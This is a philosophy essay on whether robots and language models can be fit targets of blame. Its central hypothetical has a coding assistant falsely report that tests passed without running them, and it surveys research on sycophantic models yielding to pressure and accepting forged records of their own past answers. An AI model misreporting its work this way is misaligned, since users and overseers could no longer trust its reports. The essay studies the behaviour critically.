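Suppose a care robot leaves an elderly man on the floor all night. His daughter shouts at it, and it apologizes in a suitable tone and never does it again. She may feel no better, because she doesn't believe it is sorry. Dina Babushkina, whose argument Gogoshin discusses, thinks robots lack the psychology that blame needs. They can't feel guilty or be hurt by condemnation, so there is nothing to forgive, and blaming them would create a "blame vacuum".

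Gogoshin replies that being responsible for something is different from being someone it is appropriate to blame openly. This is true of people. The friend may decide not to reproach the liar because he is ill, although he is still to blame. But the friend's reason is temporary, whereas it might *never* be appropriate to blame the robot. This is a serious problem for Gogoshin because she uses our practices of blame to find out what a responsible agent is.

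She has a better reply about the people we already live with. Someone with a severe addiction or mental disorder may also be unable to respond as the people he has hurt want him to. She proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends for them, and give victims something they could not get from the wrongdoer. Such institutions could help the daughter too, but they would do so by taking over what a responsible agent normally does, so they don't make the robot look any more responsible.

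The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the robot's lack of feeling as less of an obstacle. It argues that engineers should build military robots that are sensitive to the moral considerations in their work and responsive to human criticism and blame. Because such robots could not feel pain, punishing them would not wrong them. The essay makes a good case for wanting machines that people can correct, but whether the correction would be blame depends on how the robot took it. An officer who tells a robot that it fired too close to a school may want it to care about the children, but he would also be satisfied, and perhaps more confident, if it simply stopped firing near schools.

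### Values that engineers put there

Hakli and Mäkelä imagine robots that are conscious, have emotions, understand moral reasons and reflect critically on their own values. They argue that even these robots might not be responsible, because of how they came to be that way. When critics say instead that robots lack some capacity, engineers can reply by promising to build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument avoids that reply.

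Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Alfred Mele, who describes two equally hard-working philosophers with the same values and abilities. One came to love her work in the ordinary way. The other loves it only because her dean had her brainwashed to make her more productive. Mele thinks that only the first is autonomous, although their present psychology does not differ. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like the brainwashed philosopher, because engineers gave it its values for their own purposes. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) makes the same argument and also discusses whether people and robots together could form a responsible agent. In the abstract of a talk based on that paper, Hakli extends the argument to AI agents in general.

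But the philosopher had values of her own before the dean interfered, and the brainwashers bypassed her ability to reflect on them. A new robot has no earlier values to override, so it is more like a baby, who also doesn't choose her genes or parents. Gogoshin makes the related point that parents try to "program" children with praise and blame, yet children can still change course. A sufficiently complex robot might also be programmed only in this weak sense.

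Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values and works for peace. They wonder whether we could tell the same story about a robot. If we could, being built in a factory would not seem to disqualify the robot permanently from being held responsible. On the scaffolding view, what a robot's makers gave it would matter less as its own exchanges with people changed it.

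This answer assumes that the makers then leave the robot alone. Hakli and Mäkelä say that their argument about groups does not fully apply to robots, since members always control a group but a finished robot can act without continuous human control. A robot whose manufacturer can change its values overnight is more like a group. Suppose someone in its care complains and the robot learns to be more patient, but the manufacturer reverses the change because it slows the robot down. The robot could not keep what it learned, so that person would do better to complain to the manufacturer.

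### Whether blaming a machine shields its makers

In a Finnish article on whether robots could be morally responsible, Visala raises the worry that if a system could be responsible for its actions, its manufacturers, users and programmers might escape responsibility. Gogoshin takes the related danger of scapegoating seriously, but points out that responsibility is hard to assign in any long technological chain, whether or not the machine counts as an agent.

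Pettit argues that if only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange to do harm through a company so that nobody was to blame for most of it. Holding the company responsible closes this gap. The directors can still be to blame for setting up a bad procedure, and an employee for following an order he should have refused.

The same is true of robots in principle. Several parties can each be fully responsible for the same harm, just as two burglars who work together are each guilty of the whole burglary. But someone still has to pay any compensation. When an American jury awarded $10 million in 1983 to the family of a man killed by an industrial robot, the robot's manufacturer had to pay.

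If courts divided liability between manufacturers and their robots, manufacturers could lose the financial incentive to fix faults. Suppose a fault in a robot will cause £100,000 of harm and would cost £50,000 to fix. A manufacturer that has to pay for all the harm saves £50,000 by fixing the fault. If a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the robot, which owns nothing, the manufacturer pays only £40,000 and saves £10,000 by not fixing it. The victims lose the other £60,000. A legislature could prevent this by making the manufacturer pay in full whatever the robot's moral status, much as employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work.

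The law can't so easily determine whom people are angry with. If the daughter of the man who lay on the floor directs her anger at the robot, its designers may never hear from her. On the scaffolding view, this is a loss even if she gets full compensation, because the designers could learn from her what they owe to patients. Such learning is more likely when people are angry at a company than at a robot, since anger at a company usually reaches somebody who works there.

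## Which conditions a language model could meet

Priya asks a coding assistant to fix the card payment code on her shop's website and then run the tests. The assistant changes the code and reports that all the tests passed. She puts the new version online, and it charges several customers twice. She reads the log and finds that the assistant never ran the tests. "You told me they passed, and I relied on that," she writes.

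The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains first to continue text and then to respond helpfully to users. On McGeer's view, Priya's rebuke is fitting only if the assistant is the kind of thing that rebukes can make more responsive to moral reasons. McGeer's minimal requirement, account of skill, work with Pettit and note on blaming the dead suggest seven conditions, and a language model could meet only some of them.

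### Recognizing a moral complaint

Priya points out that the tests had not run, but she also complains that the assistant misled her when she was relying on it. A model that registered only the correction would run the tests and carry on. To register the complaint, it would have to treat the report as wrong even if the code had turned out to be fine. It would also have to recognize that the same complaint applies to anything else it told her without checking.

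Models seem fairly good at finding the moral features of a situation described to them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases, then changed morally irrelevant details. The models often then listed a different number of moral features, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. The paper acknowledges that such a test is better at exposing unreliable models than at certifying reliable ones.

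Language models' verdicts are less consistent than their lists of relevant considerations. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. When they reworded a fifth of the dilemmas in two ways, each model preferred the same answer in all three versions for only 50 to 75% of them. Many of the changes were probably small, because the models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order. Irrelevant emotional details may matter more. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites research by Shaw and colleagues in which such details shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model can list considerations well and still give inconsistent verdicts, since people can also list the right considerations and then weigh them differently depending on their mood.

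For a plain written complaint like Priya's, current models probably meet the recognition condition, though some philosophers would say that a model cannot really recognize a moral complaint at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to use morally relevant information properly from a strong sense of moral competence, which includes motivation and concern for others. It denies that current models are competent in the strong sense, but recognizing a complaint needs only the weaker ability. The anthropologist from another planet, for example, understood resentment without caring about it.

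### Changing what it does

An apology at the start of an assistant's reply is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next. One of the models tested in *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) opened about 80% of its replies to a challenge by conceding to the user, but it then changed only a fifth of its right answers and a third of its wrong ones.

Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, got 660 of 1,000 questions right at first. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply to the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so it gained about 147 right answers and lost about 90. When limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

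So criticism can lead a model to do better, at least on factual questions. But Lee's models had no chance to reason before giving their first answers, and some of the improvement may have come from getting that chance later. A polite request to answer again might have worked just as well. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) has a better design for separating these effects. It presents a moral verdict as the model's own, then compares 13 lines that challenge the verdict with a neutral line.

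Testing Priya's assistant would require a similar comparison. If she had written only "Please run the tests", it would presumably have run them. Her complaint has an effect as a complaint only if the assistant also does something that the request would not have led to, such as telling her which of its other reports it never checked. This seems possible in principle. The experiments show that models change their answers under criticism, but not that they change their conduct because of what the critic was complaining about.

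### Accepting the charge or contesting it

Priya could be mistaken. Perhaps the assistant did run the tests and she opened the wrong log. If so, it should politely tell her and show her the right one.

If an assistant apologizes whether or not it was at fault, its apology gives the user almost no evidence of fault. Suppose half of all complaints are sound, and the assistant admits fault in response to 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the baseless ones. When it admits fault, there is about a 51% chance that it was at fault. If it admitted fault in response to only 10% of the baseless ones, the chance would be about 90%.

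In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots apologize too readily. In October 2024 they began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer it had given them the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was sorry and wanted to make things right, although nothing in the conversation showed what it had told them or whether it had been wrong. Chatbots have changed since then, so the exchange is better evidence of what to test for than of how current models behave.

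Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield more to pressure toward right answers than toward wrong ones. They gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, and added remarks saying that experts or most people favoured one of the two answers. On factual questions, strong remarks favouring the right answer corrected 40.2% of wrong answers, while strong remarks favouring the wrong answer overturned 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models did not distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

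This conclusion is too strong. Before being pressured, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, we shouldn't expect it to follow pressure towards those answers more often than pressure away from them. So the experiment mainly shows that these models couldn't reproduce the benchmark's answers in this format. The remarks also contained no arguments, and the models, which included GPT-4o and several from the Llama family, were not the most recent.

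A second result is harder to dismiss. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to reason briefly before answering, the models gave in to moral pressure more often in both directions, about 51% of the time. They also sampled moral cases in which a model had abandoned the benchmark's answer, and in 81.6% of these the pressure had distorted the reasoning itself. Lee, by contrast, found that giving the model room to reason helped. The results may differ because Lee's challenge did not suggest another answer, so the model had to work the question out again, while Kim and Flanigan's remarks gave it an answer to rationalize. If so, Priya would learn more by writing "Did you run the tests?" than by writing "Admit that you lied."

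Wang and Koch did give their models arguments, and the models closed a smaller share of the gap when the position argued for was further from their own. They closed 30 to 50% of the gap when the position was one or two points away on the scale, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. The quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, explained little of this difference. The pattern was mostly absent in a small test with 17 factual questions.

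Ignoring distant opinions can be sensible, since many are wrong. But someone whose moral views are badly mistaken needs to hear from people who strongly disagree with him, as Danny needed to hear from people outside his gang. Wang and Koch think that models have picked up such habits from human writing and should respond to the strength of reasons instead. Their experiment can't show how often the models failed to do this, because the dilemmas had no agreed answers.

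It might seem that a company could solve the problem by telling its model to stand firm. Researchers have tried this with mixed results:

- Lee's instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.
- Kim and Flanigan's instruction to judge independently of other people's opinions roughly halved how often the models gave in to moral pressure, but it reduced good changes as much as bad ones.
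- *SWAY* (2026), which tested six models, found that an instruction against sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) could make it worse.

Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity directly, with the model answering without reasoning first. Under the strongest version of this change, the model never abandoned a right answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. A model changed in this way would contest Priya's complaint whether or not she was right.

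Contesting a charge also requires making the disagreement clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often bury their disagreement with a user's false claim in affirmative phrases. In its study with 300 people, the structure and phrasing of a model's disagreement were related to how well it corrected their beliefs. If the assistant tells Priya that she raises an excellent point and doesn't mention the right log until its fourth sentence, she may think it has admitted fault.

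In principle, a model could accept sound complaints and reject baseless ones. Some models already do this better than chance on factual questions. The evidence on moral complaints is mostly discouraging, but nobody in these experiments accused a model of a specific wrong and then gave it a way to check the accusation.

### Caring what an audience thinks

McGeer and Pettit think an audience makes people more sensitive to reasons. Priya's assistant would fit their account if the thought of her relying on its report led it to run the tests. It would also have to treat her as a guide to what it ought to do, not just as someone to please.

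The effects researchers have measured tend to go the other way. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. It compared each model's independent verdict on a post with what it told the person who wrote the post. Claude changed its verdict least, but it still told people they were not at fault in 27.7% of the cases where it had independently judged that they were. The opposite change was much rarer. Having an audience seems to have made these models less truthful with people about what they had done.

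A model can also agree with audiences whose views conflict. The model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) agreed with false statements of hard fact less than 6% of the time. But on topics where it showed no stable opinion, it agreed with the user an average of 93.2% of the time, whichever side the user took. Someone who accepted other people's judgment as a guide would be more selective.

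Models show signs of greater independence in group discussions. Wang and Koch had a model discuss each dilemma with three copies of itself that had been assigned positions. The more capable models usually kept their confidence in their first view when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, they abandoned it in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the less capable models. But the number of opponents is not a reason to change a view either, so a model that holds out against two critics and gives way to three is still not deciding whom to listen to by the quality of their judgment.

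It is also unclear whether a model that agrees with everyone cares about its standing. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may have different problems, with one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict. Both descriptions may attribute motives that the models don't have. If a company trained a model on users' ratings and users gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, the model could have learned to agree without caring what the current user thinks of it.

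Researchers could tell the assistant before some tasks that an experienced engineer will read its report, and before others that nobody will. If it ran the tests more often when it expected the engineer to read the report, and also when it was only reminded of what she would look for, it would behave roughly as McGeer and Pettit describe. If it only worded its reports more cautiously, it would be more like Paul, the manager who credited his juniors to stay popular. But a model might not need to meet this condition. Some people rely on fixed moral principles more than on an audience, and if an assistant always ran the tests because users depend on them, ignoring who was watching would hardly make it less responsive to reasons.

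### Keeping what it learns

Suppose the assistant responds perfectly. It admits that it never ran the tests, runs them, finds the fault and checks its other reports. Priya closes the window and opens a new one the next morning.

Her complaint will usually leave the model itself unchanged. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which the company sets during training and which a conversation does not normally change. Her complaint could affect the model's replies within that conversation because it was part of the text the model was continuing. Magnus and colleagues note that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, and that where a memory feature exists, users may lack access to it or turn it off.

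If Priya's assistant has such a memory, it might save a note telling it to run the tests before reporting on them. The note would work like a nurse's checklist, but it would be closer to a skill if the assistant also applied the same rule to backups, emails and anything else it might claim to have done. Ryle thought that each performance of a skill modifies the next, and a note could have this effect without changing the model's weights. But the assistant would have improved only in its dealings with Priya.

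A note is also easy to forge. Wang and Koch falsely told models that they had earlier chosen a particular answer to a dilemma, one the models did not favour. GPT-4o then preferred that answer 90% of the time, compared with 29% when Wang and Koch attributed it to "some people". Newer models did so less often, at rates from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. Most of the models kept between a quarter and a half of these false commitments after hearing an argument for their original view, although the experimenters repeated the false history along with the argument. A person who learns from blame usually remembers what he did, but a model may accept whatever record someone gives it, which is another reason why Priya's assistant needs access to the log.

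Training can make a change last. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that trained systems keep their abilities without practice, which suggests that a model could keep a lesson better than a person does. Whether the lesson carries over to new cases matters more. Lee, Kim and Flanigan, and Wang and Koch all measure how a model responds to pressure on a question it is already considering, so their results don't settle whether lessons carry over.

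### Which entity Priya is blaming

McGeer adds in a note that the blamer must be connected to the wrongdoer in a way that lets the wrongdoer respond. Priya is connected to something, since she gets a reply, but the "you" in her message could refer to several things, and they differ in what they can do about her complaint.

The conversation produced the false report and can answer Priya, but nothing from it carries forward after it ends unless a memory feature saves it. The trained model can carry a change forward, but it learns nothing from Priya until the company trains it again, and meanwhile it is producing thousands of other conversations that her complaint doesn't reach. The company didn't write the report, but it sold her the assistant that did, and it can read her complaint, retrain the model and refund her customers.

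By the time the company uses her complaint, it may be training the next model, and the one that misled her may no longer be in use. Her complaint would then improve a successor instead of the model that misled her. If a woman's resentment of a dishonest builder only made his apprentice more honest, we would not say that it had scaffolded the builder.

The best candidate for a fit target of blame may be the model and the company together. On Pettit's account, companies respond to blame through the people who work in them, and a company's engineers could make the effects of a complaint last beyond the conversation. Priya's complaint would then help to build an assistant that is more honest with users. But the combination would be a fit target in the way that a ferry company is, with people doing much of the responding, and this would not show that the model was a fit target by itself.

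People do not always divide blame so carefully. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment based on publicized AI failures. Participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly when its failure was moral, but they did not judge the company, its programmers or its users any more harshly. Priya may likewise be so angry with the assistant that she never writes to the company, and then nobody who could retrain the model would hear from her.

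Somebody may also ask Priya why she put the code online without opening the log. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person in charge of an AI agent first owes others an explanation, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. Priya might say that the assistant had reported its tests accurately a hundred times before. That could excuse her without making the assistant a fit target for blame instead.

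### What would make the rebuke scaffolding

The model must look at the log before it agrees with Priya, because a confession it would have made whether or not she was right is worthless. If she is right, it should say that it reported a result it did not have, and treat this as wrong because she relied on the report. It should then check its other claims without waiting for her to ask about each one.

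The assistant can answer Priya's complaint about the tests only if it has access to the log and enough room to reason, and if she is willing to hear that she opened the wrong file. She can also check whether the lesson carries over to other tasks, for example by asking it an hour later to back up the customer database and tell her when it has finished. If it confirms that the backup exists before reporting success, her complaint may have made it more careful about what it tells her in general.

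Most lasting changes to the model come from the company's training. Suppose the company records only that Priya rated the reply poorly, and trains the model to avoid low ratings. The model might learn to run tests, or it might learn to write reports that users do not question. Either habit would raise its ratings as long as few users read the log.

The company could instead add a rule that blocks the words "tests passed" unless a log exists. This would protect Priya, but it would be more like fitting a guard on a machine than teaching anyone. For the rebuke to scaffold the model, the company would have to confirm that the complaint was sound, then train the model on exchanges in which it works out what it owed the user and acts on that. The training would also have to include baseless complaints, so that the model did not learn to admit fault whenever a user complained.

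The company could check the result by counting the model's false claims before and after training. In an invented example, the model at first falsely claims to have done something in 80 of 1,000 tasks that involve tests, and in 80 of 1,000 that involve backups. The company then trains it only on complaints about tests. If the counts fall to 10 for tests and stay at 80 for backups, the model has learned a rule about tests. If they fall to 10 for tests and 15 for backups, and stay there when the model has been told that nobody will see the log, it has learned something more like honesty about its own work.

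Even then, it may be unclear whether the model or the engineers learned from the complaint. If the engineers read Priya's message and designed new training exercises in response, they were the ones who responded to its meaning, and then they changed the model. The model plays a larger part if the training has it consider the complaint and builds on its own better answers. This is a matter of degree, as it is with children, whose parents also decide which lessons to teach.

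### Experiencing blame as address

McGeer requires that a fit target of the reactive attitudes experience them as moral address. Whether a language model could meet this condition depends on which of two senses of "experience" she needs.

On a functional reading, the assistant experiences Priya's message as address if the content of her complaint affects how it responds. This means treating the message as a demand for an answer, answering or disputing the demand, and adjusting what it does accordingly. Researchers could test this by sending four versions of the rebuke, varying whether it is calm or angry and whether it is justified or baseless. The assistant would be responding to the complaint if its response depended mostly on whether the rebuke was justified. If the response depended mostly on how angry Priya sounded, the assistant would be more like the dog that learns to stay off the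 sofa.

Current models would probably get a mixed result. *SWAY* found that they shifted their answers, including moral judgments, when a user merely phrased a question as if the answer were settled. But better training might reduce this fault, and nothing about it suggests that a machine could never pass.

Some philosophers argue that a machine could not meet these conditions, however it behaved. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments, and that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that people in a conversation keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. Others can keep score of a model in this way, but the model keeps no score itself. On this view, Priya can hold the assistant to its claim about the tests, but the assistant can't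 hold itself or her to anything.

Keshet's description of how a model works does not settle the matter by itself, because a complete description of the cells in Priya's brain would also leave out reasons and commitments, and she has both. The point about keeping score is more useful because we can tell from it what a model would have to do. If an assistant noticed by itself that it had claimed more than it had checked, and withdrew the claim, it would be keeping something like a score. A defender of *Asymmetric Communication* could say that this only imitates scorekeeping, but would then need to explain what is missing apart from consciousness.

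Magnus and colleagues also argue that learning to say "I apologize" from human writing does not give a model first-person beliefs. Some models easily accept invented answers as their own, which supports this argument. On the functional reading, though, telling its own reports from those falsely attributed to it is another ability a model could improve. An assistant that could do this reliably would have at least part of what an apology needs.

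On the other reading, the assistant must be conscious, so that being blamed feels like something to it, as it does to the liar when his friend tells him he has let her down. There is no agreed theory of consciousness that would settle whether any language model is conscious. The assistant's writing is also poor evidence, because a model trained on millions of human apologies could write a moving one whether or not it felt anything. If McGeer's view requires this reading, nobody can yet say whether a model could be a fit target of blame, even if it met the other conditions.

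Her text gives some support to each. A functional account could explain what she wants to explain about susceptibility, unless being "aware" of a demand means being conscious of it. But she expects human emotions to matter a great deal, and the wrongdoer in her account feels sorry.

The example of the dog suggests that the functional reading explains most of what moral address requires. A scolded dog very probably feels something, but it is disqualified because it doesn't understand the complaint at all. Consciousness is therefore not enough for moral address, and if blame is only supposed to improve an agent's sensitivity to reasons, it is hard to see why the agent would also need to be conscious.

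It may be needed for McGeer's claim that withholding feedback from people fails to respect them. If there is nobody to wrong, Priya hasn't failed to respect anyone by closing the window without giving feedback. Blame might be able to improve a model that met only the functional conditions, even if the model was not owed any.

| Condition | Could a model meet it in principle? | Verdict on the evidence so far |
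|---|---|---|
| Recognizing criticism as a moral demand | Yes, if recognition does not require concern | Probably met for plain written complaints |
| Changing conduct because of the criticism | Yes | Partly met: criticism changes answers, but it is unclear how far the reasons behind it do |
| Accepting or contesting the charge as the reasons warrant | Yes | Partly met on factual questions, not shown on moral ones |
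| Caring about standing with an audience | Yes on a functional reading of "caring", and it may not be necessary | Not shown: users' opinions often make models less truthful |
| Keeping the change as a skill does | Yes, through memory or further training | Not met by a conversation alone; carry-over to new cases not shown |
| Being suitably connected to the blamer | Yes, if the company passes complaints on to training | Met for an answer within the conversation; lasting change depends on the company |
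| Experiencing blame as address, functional reading | Disputed, but no decisive objection | Partly met at best |
| Experiencing blame as address, conscious reading | Unknown | Unknown |
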